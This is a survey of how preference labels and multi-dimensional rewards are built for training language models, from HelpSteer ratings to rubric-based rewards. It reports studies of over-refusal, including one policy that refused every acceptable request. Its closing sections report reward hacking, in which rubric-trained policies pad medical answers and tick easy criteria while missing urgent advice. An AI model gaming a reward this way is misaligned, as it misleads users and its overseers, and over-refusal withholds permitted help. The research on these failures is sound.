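When preferred and rejected responses come from different models, training can pick up on the models' writing habits instead of the intended dimension. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired preferred responses from GPT-4o with rejected ones from the policy itself, using safety prompts. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps, which suggests that the policy was learning from an easy cue.

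The resulting policies were much less safe than those trained on pairs of their own responses. The researchers tested six models on harmful requests and counted how often an AI grader gave an answer the worst possible rating for harm. The average rate was 54% when GPT-4o's responses were the preferred ones, 14% when a reward model picked the best and worst of the policy's own responses, and 22% when it picked them from a pool of 11 models. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning were almost the same for every method, so they did not reveal the safety problem.

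Part of the difference may come from labelling, since nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was actually the safer one in each pair. The pool of 11 models did much better with a reward model choosing, even though its responses came from many sources. Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the cue from a similar dataset that used human-chosen responses. Matching the average length changed the rate from 51% to 49%, cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%, and matching relevance left it at 53%, so the policies had learned something other than these three features.

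A designer can avoid the most obvious cue by having the same model write or rewrite both responses, as in RLCD and in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test pairs. The designer can also train the reward model to ignore the cues that remain. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a model alter a response and then restore it, and labels the original and the restored version a tie. It also places two answers under a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. Such ties cannot correct for a side effect that always accompanies the intended change. For instance, if every correction of a false premise also sounds colder, the restored version will sound warm again, so the tie will contain no difference in warmth for the reward model to ignore.

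Pairs can also be too unlike what the policy writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got larger gains from judging two of the policy's own responses than from using other models' responses, and Wang and colleagues' safest policies learned entirely from their own output. Using the policy's own responses is not strictly necessary, since Geng and colleagues' policy improved when trained on responses from a different model family. But a policy that already corrects false claims, and puts the correction in the fourth paragraph, will gain little from pairs in which the rejected response agrees with the claim. It needs pairs that contrast a prominent correction with a buried one, and the designer will only know to write them after reading the policy's current responses.

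## Labelling responses one dimension at a time

When a labeller only picks the better of two responses, the label doesn't record why that response is better, even if the pair was carefully written. Labellers can instead judge each response on several named dimensions. NVIDIA has published several HelpSteer datasets since 2023 and has changed what it asks labellers over that time, so the series shows how well this approach has worked.

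Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, objected that existing preference datasets did not specify what made a response helpful, which let models learn to favour length for its own sake. They had labellers rate each response from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four other attributes:

- **Correctness:** whether the response includes all the relevant facts and no errors.
- **Coherence:** whether it is consistent and clear.
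- **Complexity:** whether writing it takes deep expertise or only a basic command of the language.
- **Verbosity:** how much detail it contains.

A labeller might rate the two responses about the Great Wall like this.

| Attribute | Brief correction | Lengthy agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 1 |
| Correctness | 4 | 0 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 4 |

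The ratings record that the better response was both truer and shorter, but not which of the two earned it the higher helpfulness rating.

About 200 American labellers who had passed a training course rated 37,120 responses, up to four for each prompt. Correctness had a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for about 73% of the variation in helpfulness (0.8525² ≈ 0.73). The four attributes together also accounted for 73%, so the other three hardly improved the prediction.

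### HelpSteer2 and its correlations

Each response in the first dataset had only one labeller. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 labellers for the second, *HelpSteer2*, and had at least three rate each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the roughly 10% of samples where even those differed by more than two points. In total, the team and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations. The finished dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts, and most of the prompts are real requests that ChatGPT users had shared.

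The team trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 and on three older datasets, then tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The last column gives accuracy on the test's hard chat questions, where both responses are fairly good.

| Training data | What labellers gave | Approximate size | Overall | Hard chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | Five ratings per response | 21,000 responses | 88.8 | 80.3 |
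| Open Assistant | Ratings of quality, creativity and humour | 59,000 conversations | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Overall comparisons | 160,000 pairs | 73.9 | 54.6 |
| HelpSteer | Five ratings per response | 37,000 responses | 66.1 | 59.7 |

HelpSteer2, a small dataset with named attributes, easily beat a much larger set of overall comparisons. But the attributes do not explain the result, because the original HelpSteer used the same five and came last. HelpSteer2 also had more varied prompts, responses written by stronger models, and several labellers for each response. The team had also tuned the training settings on HelpSteer2 and reused them for the other datasets.

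In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose to 0.943, so a straight-line prediction of one rating from the other accounts for 89% of the variation (0.943 squared). Predicting a response's correctness from its helpfulness rating alone would give a typical error of about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, and some of that error is probably labeller noise. Paying for both ratings therefore adds little information.

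The correlation describes only the responses in this dataset, so it doesn't show that correctness and helpfulness are the same thing. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more decisive in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the responses were coherent. The same people gave both ratings, so their general impression of a response may have influenced both. If the data contained more accurate but useless responses, such as a true statement about the wall that ignored the user's question, the correlation would fall and the second rating would be more useful.

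Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.060 with helpfulness, so almost all the information in the verbosity rating is new, but on average it is of little use for predicting which response is better. A correlation near zero can also hide opposite effects, since detail may improve a tutorial and spoil a simple correction. Wang and colleagues argue that training a reward model to predict verbosity separately helps it distinguish length from quality.

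Labellers also agreed much less about some attributes than others. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement after all the filtering was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Discarding the ratings that disagreed most would itself have raised these figures, so agreement would be lower without that filtering.

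### Ratings against pairwise choices

After rating both HelpSteer2 responses, the labellers also chose between them on a six-step scale from "much better" to "much worse", with no option for a tie. NVIDIA released these choices in a second paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which compares the two kinds of label on the same prompts and responses. The choices closely followed the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The five-point rating scale is too coarse to record these smaller differences.

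The team trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter model, using different labels each time. One method multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, so a pair labelled "much better" counted three times as much as one labelled "slightly better".

| Labels used | RewardBench accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings alone | 93.0 |
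| Pairwise choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Pairwise choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then the same ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairwise choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the label matters little if training uses all the information in it. Most of the gaps between the models' scores are too small to support a finer ranking. Chance alone could move each score by about half a point, and the team used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report. The team also tuned the weights on the five attributes to RewardBench, but the five-attribute model still did no better than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

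The choice of label made a larger difference when the team trained a policy with DPO. On a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, the policy trained on pairwise choices scored 40.4, and the one trained on pairs made from helpfulness ratings 32.6. The starting model had scored 38.1, so training on the converted ratings made it worse on this test. A developer who plans to use DPO therefore has some reason to collect choices directly.

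Labellers still had written guidelines for these pairwise choices, which ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They were to prefer a response that challenged a false premise in the question, and to choose the shorter response if two were otherwise tied. Anyone following these rules would choose the brief correction about the wall and call it "much better" because the other response is wrong.

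Labellers also explained their choices in writing. A language model classified 61% of the explanations as discussing correctness or completeness, 24% as discussing length and only 1.4% as discussing agreement with the user or matching the user's style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guidelines kept labellers focused on substance. But people can't always identify what swayed them, and these labellers had just rated correctness and verbosity, which may have brought those words to mind.

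### HelpSteer3's return to one question

NVIDIA dropped the attribute ratings in its next preference dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five people compared the responses in each pair, rated the strength of their preference on the same scale as before, and gave a reason in one or two sentences. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor. It also covers programming, science and 13 languages besides English. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency for the other languages.

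The team trained the same starting model on different parts of the data and tested the resulting models on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which measures how well a model tells correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Training data | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
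| English pairs only | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Pairs in other languages only | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |

Training on all the new data gave only slightly better results than training on the older dataset. Using either part of the new data alone worked better than using both, so which pairs went into training mattered more than how many.

Much of the difference between the two parts came from how length affected the reward models. When a correct response and a flawed one were both concise, the model trained on the English pairs chose the correct one 84.6% of the time. When the flawed response was long, that fell to 59.8%. The model trained on other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A brief correction competing with a lengthy agreement is this kind of pair, so the English model would often get it wrong. The original HelpSteer ratings were meant to prevent this fault.

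The missing ratings may not be the cause. NVIDIA's earlier reward model, which learned from helpfulness ratings and then pairwise choices, was right 48% of the time on the RM-Bench questions where style favours the wrong response. The new English model was right 71% of the time. But the earlier model did not use the verbosity ratings, so this comparison doesn't test their effect.

NVIDIA's change does not prove that labelling by dimension had failed, because the team did not also rate the new pairs by attribute, which would have allowed a comparison. The change does fit the evidence from HelpSteer2, where one helpfulness rating did as well as five attributes, and where labellers showed preferences between responses with equal ratings when asked to choose. The new guidelines built on the old ones, so labellers still applied criteria but combined them before recording an answer.

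Written reasons keep some of the information that this leaves out, and labellers can use them to point out faults that no list includes, but they are harder to use in training. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to train one model to write an explanation before choosing and another only to name the winner. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second scored 90.0. The explanations were free-form and covered only about 6,600 pairs, so a larger or more structured set might do better. For now, written reasons are most useful for checking what labellers paid attention to.

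### Ratings from an AI grader

Human ratings on several dimensions are expensive, and researchers began using AI graders instead as early as 2023. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate four responses to each of 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A truthful response fitted the facts and did not contradict itself, and an honest one expressed uncertainty where the model did not know the answer.

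To make the ratings consistent, the team gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, showed it all four responses together and had it justify its ratings. The responses came from 17 models, including large and small members of the same families. The same writing style therefore appeared in both good and bad responses, which made it harder for a reward model to use style as a stand-in for quality.

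Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model on GPT-4's overall scores for the same responses. Averaged over four tests of human preferences, this model was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a model trained on the average of the four aspect scores. About three quarters of the difference came from one test of long answers to questions, where the overall-score model was right 62.0% of the time and the aspect-score model 65.2%.

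That small advantage may not come from naming aspects. GPT-4 scored the aspects of all four responses together, but gave each response its overall score separately. The team acknowledges that scoring responses side by side makes it easier to apply one standard to all of them. Both reward models were also trained on several human preference datasets, which would have made them more alike.

Later work found other weaknesses in UltraFeedback. The HelpSteer3 paper points out that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 inherits its errors, and that GPT-4 scored only 86% as a grader on RewardBench. GPT-4 also favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its labels to build competing products. The HelpSteer2-Preference paper cites a separate study in which a small model trained on UltraFeedback scored close to chance on RewardBench's hard chat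 questions. Graders have improved greatly since, but one that wrongly accepts that the wall is visible from the Moon will still give the long response that agrees high marks for both truthfulness and helpfulness.

### Asking which features mattered

Labellers can also point out which features decided their choice, without rating every feature. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with imaginary mushrooms that had six features, such as colour, smell and weight. A person chose between two mushrooms, compared them feature by feature, and described the features that mattered. The researchers assumed that anything the person left out was irrelevant to that choice.

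This assumption turns one answer into several training pairs. Suppose two numbers describe each mushroom, its poison content and its weight, and a person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because it contains less poison. If weight is irrelevant, swapping the weights should not change the preference, so (0, 2) should also beat (10, 1). If five features are irrelevant and differ between the mushrooms, swapping them in every combination gives 31 extra pairs.

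The reward model then trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on overall choices + β × loss on feature choices

Each loss has the Bradley–Terry form, and β was 0.5 in the experiments. In simulations with perfectly consistent answers, this method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than training on overall choices alone. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also held when the researchers used real people's written descriptions of which flights they preferred.

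Thirty-six people then tried the mushroom task, with 12 answering each type of question. Their answers showed the same pattern. Those who compared every feature took longer than those who made only overall choices, and found it harder to describe their preferences. Those who made overall choices and also described what mattered did not take significantly longer than those who only chose, though groups of 12 are too small to rule out a modest difference.

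The mushroom task was unusually easy to divide into features because Peng and colleagues told participants how much each feature was worth, and a mushroom's total value was the sum. The team acknowledges that swapping features is much harder in text. If a labeller prefers the brief correction about the wall "because it's true", someone has to write a long correction and a brief agreement to make the corresponding swap. The new label would also be wrong if length had influenced the labeller and they hadn't mentioned it.

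### How instructions change the choice

Naming a dimension can change the preferences that people express. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned how the game awarded points, then compared pairs of short routes. They could judge a route by the points collected along it, or by how close its decisions were to the best available. These rules sometimes favour different routes, because a vehicle can pick up coins while driving away from its valuable destination.

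The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other:

- **Showing the numbers.** Displaying each route's score under a rule made choices follow that rule more closely. About 40 people saw each version. Developers could not do this in practice, because they do not know the true scores in advance.
- **Training.** Teaching ten people to apply each rule also had a clear effect. When other groups learned a rule in one game and then judged routes in another, the habit of counting points carried over, but the habit of judging decisions did not. The researchers suspect that the harder rule had tired people out.
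- **Changing the question.** Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices slightly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. Each group had only nine people.

In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly shifted people towards a different one. A developer who rewrites a question therefore needs to check how the new wording affects people's answers.

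Labels that follow a rule more closely are not always better for training. People trained to count points did so more consistently, but reward models fitted to their choices led to worse play than those fitted to untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the counting rule, which can leave the underlying rewards undetermined.

Results from a game may not carry over to written responses, but HelpSteer3 contains a similar case. NVIDIA told its programming labellers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed good style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on those pairs scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code problems, while one trained only on science pairs scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions caused the lower score, because the test counts only whether code is correct, but they did not collect labels without those instructions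 to check. Skywork's researchers have tested instructions more directly by showing annotators the attributes that a good response should have.

### Several ratings or more comparisons

A developer with a fixed budget has to weigh extra ratings against extra comparisons. HelpSteer2 collected five ratings for each of two responses from an average of 3.41 people, or about 34 ratings per prompt. Labellers spend much of their time reading the responses and checking facts, so 34 ratings cost less than 34 times as much as one overall comparison.

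Suppose reading and checking a pair takes four minutes and each judgement takes 20 seconds. One overall comparison then takes 4 minutes 20 seconds, and ten ratings take 7 minutes 20 seconds, about 1.7 times as long. With the same labelling time, the developer could instead collect about 70% more overall comparisons. On the trend that Bai and colleagues measured in 2022, that would raise accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. In the HelpSteer2 tests, rating four attributes besides helpfulness did not improve accuracy.

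Having several people judge the same pair costs more than adding attributes, because each extra person has to read the whole pair, but it lets a developer find and remove doubtful labels. When Wang and colleagues put back the 10% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which people disagreed most, accuracy fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and it fell to 92.3 when they also used every label instead of the three that agreed best. They did not test spending the same money on about three times as many pairs with one label each.

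Rating each response saves more work over comparing every pair as the number of responses to a prompt grows. Sixteen responses need 16 helpfulness ratings but 120 pairwise comparisons. Ranking the responses also avoids most of that work, and it separates close responses that would get equal ratings.

Separate attribute ratings are most useful when a developer expects to change how much each attribute counts. NVIDIA's guidelines put correctness ahead of formatting, so every overall choice its labellers made reflects that order. If the company later wanted formatting to count for less, or brevity for more, it would have to collect new choices, whereas with separate ratings it could keep the labels and change only the weights.

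## Combining several dimensions into one training signal

Rating responses on separate dimensions gives a developer several numbers for each response, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward and DPO needs a single winner. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ is the response's score on dimension i and wᵢ is how much that dimension counts. Suppose a grader scores the two responses about the Great Wall from 0 to 4 on truthfulness, detail and friendliness.

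| Response | Truthfulness | Detail | Friendliness | R with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | R with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief correction | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Lengthy agreement | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Moving a tenth of the weight away from truthfulness changes which response wins. If detail and friendliness share the rest equally, the correction wins only when truthfulness has more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the weight. A written policy that makes truthfulness the most important dimension is consistent with both sets of weights, so it doesn't determine which response should win.

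### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights also treat every prompt alike, although safety matters more in a question about explosives than in one about algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that chooses new weights for each prompt. They took a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model and trained a new output layer to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then reads the prompt x and produces a weight gᵢ(x) for each rating. No weight is negative, and they add up to one. The final score is

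R = Σ gᵢ(x) × (sᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity)

The researchers included the subtraction because most of the ratings rose with verbosity. They set each λᵢ so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the conventional model it was built on. Accuracy rose from 65.1 to 76.8 on hard chat questions but fell from 99.4 to 96.9 on easier ones. The researchers did not report results for a version with fixed weights, so the gain may come from the additional training data rather than the gating.

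Conventional reward models have since overtaken ArmoRM. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 63.4 for ArmoRM on four newer tests, compared with 84.3 for the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which is about the same size and produces a single score.

### A limit on harm

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, put a limit on harm instead. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, C, which scores harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. The policy then has to

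maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. In practice, the algorithm maximises

average R − λ × (average C + d)

and keeps adjusting λ. When the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the policy is comfortably within the limit, λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness. The method is therefore still a weighted sum at any given moment, but the developer chooses the limit and the algorithm finds the weight.

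Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights gave smaller improvements than the adjustable one, according to GPT-4's judgements. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%.

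The team also tried the ordinary method on the first round's responses, asking workers for one overall preference and training on that. The resulting policy became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Workers also agreed less often on overall preference (62%) than on helpfulness (69%) or safety (67%) when they judged these separately.

The limit applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first applied it to every response, but switched to the average because the stricter condition was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies the limit when d is zero even though the tenth response exceeds it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the limit on the average with a high-confidence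 guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

### Rules added to a helpfulness reward

OpenAI took a different approach because its safety policy specified how a model should refuse as well as when. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided the policy into true-or-false propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or criticises the user for asking. An AI grader estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

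R(total) = R(helpfulness) + Σ wᵢφᵢ

The first term comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. To find the weights, the researchers wrote rules that rank kinds of response. If a model should refuse a request, for example, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, which ranks above compliance. They had a model write four responses of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts, then chose the weights that minimised

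loss = max(0, 1 + R(total) of the worse response − R(total) of the better response)

averaged over all pairs. The loss for a pair reaches zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model scores the lengthy agreement about the wall two points above the correction, and the two responses differ on only one proposition, "corrects the false premise". That proposition then needs a weight of at least 3. Fitting the roughly 20 weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions.

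The table shows how researchers on the team rated three policies without knowing which was which. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training signal | Responses without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
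| Helpfulness comparisons and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained with rules clearly beat the one trained on human safety comparisons on the combined score, because it refused far fewer acceptable requests. Its lead over the policy trained only for helpfulness was within the margin of error, but the two differed on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. An automated check found no unsafe content in 69% of responses from the helpfulness-only policy, 96% from the policy trained with rules and almost 100% from the policy trained on human safety comparisons. A developer who cares much more about harm than about unnecessary refusals could still prefer the human data.

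The first policy trained on the human comparisons refused every acceptable request in the team's test, because the data contained too few pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal of a safe request. The team had to fix the data before it could make the comparison above.

Applying rules requires a capable grader. The largest grader judged 94% of the propositions correctly, and the smallest judged 44% correctly. Policies trained with smaller graders refused acceptable requests more often.

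### Rubrics written for each prompt

OpenAI's propositions covered one policy area. From 2025, researchers applied the same idea to open-ended tasks in general, using prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 for a criterion the response meets and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake had a weight of 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the response one score from 1 to 10.

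They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative gains over a grader that gave a 1–10 score without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for individual prompts.

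A smaller experiment on HealthBench gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from.

| What the grader used to give its 1–10 score | Policy's HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

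Showing the grader a good answer produced about two thirds of the gain from the best rubric. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, which probably favours policies trained with rubrics. The GPQA-Diamond result does not have this problem. Gunjal and colleagues did not train a policy against a conventional reward model, so their results do not show that rubrics work better than one.

The importance labels made little difference. Policies scored 37.2% when trained with them and 38.8% when trained without them. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

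### Comparing responses one criterion at a time

The Open Rubric System, which Jia and colleagues developed at Alibaba, does include a comparison with conventional reward models. It uses an ordinary language model as the grader and gives it a "meta-rubric", a written guide to producing criteria. For each pair, the grader first lists how the two responses differ and then writes weighted criteria about those differences. It gives a verdict vₖ on each criterion, from −2 if the first response is much worse to 2 if it is much better. A program combines the verdicts:

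s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose the brief correction gets 2 for truthfulness, −1 for detail and −1 for friendliness. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, it wins by a weighted average of 0.8, but with equal weights the result is a tie. When graders compare responses directly, they don't have to give each one an absolute score, but the outcome still depends on the weights.

Comparing every pair in a group would take too many judgements, so during reinforcement learning the system picks one response at random and compares the others with it. It also adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit.

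With a 235-billion-parameter grader, the system averaged 89.4 on four tests of reward models, against 84.3 for the best conventional model, which had only 8 billion parameters. When both sides used the same 8-billion-parameter base model, the averages were 82.6 and 77.6. The rubric system scored far higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but lower on RewardBench 2 (75.1 against 78.2) and on Chinese human preferences (73.5 against 76.4). The conventional model had learned from 26 million preference pairs, while the rubric system's grader had no special training.

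Jia and colleagues then trained the same policy with each kind of reward.

| Test | Conventional reward model | Rubrics, one response at a time | Rubrics, pairs of responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark (judging creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
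| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

JudgeMark accounts for more than two thirds of the gain in the average, and emotional understanding got slightly worse. The result covers only one policy. The reward also required a lot of compute, since the grader ran on 128 GPUs and scoring took up 45% of each training step.

### Small models as graders

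Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a cheaper grader. Small models are often poor at stating whether a response meets a criterion, but their internal activity can still contain the answer. The researchers left a 1.7-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion. On science questions, the probe scored 0.835 on a measure of agreement with GPT-4o, compared with 0.443 for the model's written verdicts. For the probe used in reinforcement learning, labelling the 500 training responses cost about $2.43.

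The team used the probe's predictions as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter grader that wrote out its verdicts raised the score only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much grading time.

Probes on larger models agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often but trained worse policies, so choosing a grader by accuracy alone would have selected the worst one for training. The policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.588, while the one trained with the 8-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same extreme score, which left smaller differences within each group for GRPO to learn from.

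GPT-4o supplied both the probe's labels and the final scores, so the policy may have learned some of GPT-4o's quirks. In a blind check, the research team preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's in 72 of 100 cases, which is somewhat reassuring. The experiment compared different rubric graders but did not include a conventional reward model.

### Counting the same thing twice

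The result of any method that adds up criteria depends on how the designer has divided quality into parts. If a rubric gives equal weight to truthfulness and detail, the brief correction in the first table wins by 2.5 to 2. A designer who added "thoroughness" as a third equal criterion would probably double the weight of detail without meaning to, because each response would get the same score on both. The lengthy agreement would then win by 2.7 to 2.

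Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example in which three overlapping criteria reward one recommendation three times. In another, a response that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing line. To fix these problems, they ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more. They count each win as a fixed ratio α and compute the weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. On six tests, scoring with these weights identified the better response more often than scoring with equal weights.

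If truthfulness ranks above detail and friendliness, and those two tie, the weights are in the proportion α : 1 : 1, where α is the ratio the developer chooses. The correction about the wall wins only if α is greater than 1.5, so that choice still affects the result. Ranking criteria by importance also does not reliably prevent double counting, because near-copies of one criterion can tie and each receive a full share.

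Other methods deal directly with overlap between criteria. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives less weight to criteria whose results rise and fall together across the sampled responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria during training so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. Dropping each criterion independently half the time would remove all three copies of a triplicated requirement only one time in eight, so the method groups similar criteria and drops each group as a whole.

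Even distinct criteria with equal weights may not count equally. As *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out, graders separate good from bad responses by wider margins on some criteria than on others. If a grader gives friendly and unfriendly responses 0.9 and 0.1, but true and false ones 0.6 and 0.4, friendliness affects the combined score four times as much as truth.

### Buying off a failure

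A policy can also make up for failing the criterion that matters most by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a clear case from medical advice. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on a weighted sum of rubric criteria and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the policy's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, the kind of score that training aims to raise. Appropriateness was its score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the response makes an emergency referral clear.

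Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy's response was about 10,900 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. Two AI graders that were not given a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and found that the incentive came from the reward itself. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A correct decision about urgency adds no more to the reward than a reminder to drink water, and the reminder is much easier to produce.

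Length was not the main cause, since cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness where it was. Changing how the reward combined the criteria helped more. The researchers sorted the criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only when the response met every criterion in it:

R = Σ Wₖ × (product of the qᵢ in group k) / Σ Wₖ

Here qᵢ is 1 if the response satisfies criterion i and 0 otherwise, and Wₖ is the group's total weight. If a group contained "corrects the false premise" and "gives the wall's actual width", a response could no longer earn credit for the second while failing the first.

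Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also rewrote each group as one description with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all of the group's credit. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, but appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also varied by subject, and in writing and dialogue both graders preferred the policy trained on the ordinary sum.

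*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar reversal with stronger graders. In its medical experiment, graders with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while graders without it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The rubric omitted important ways an answer could fail. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) notes that rubrics usually list many things to include and few to avoid, which encourages padding. Its remedy is to penalize each violation by at least as much as the response could gain by adding content.

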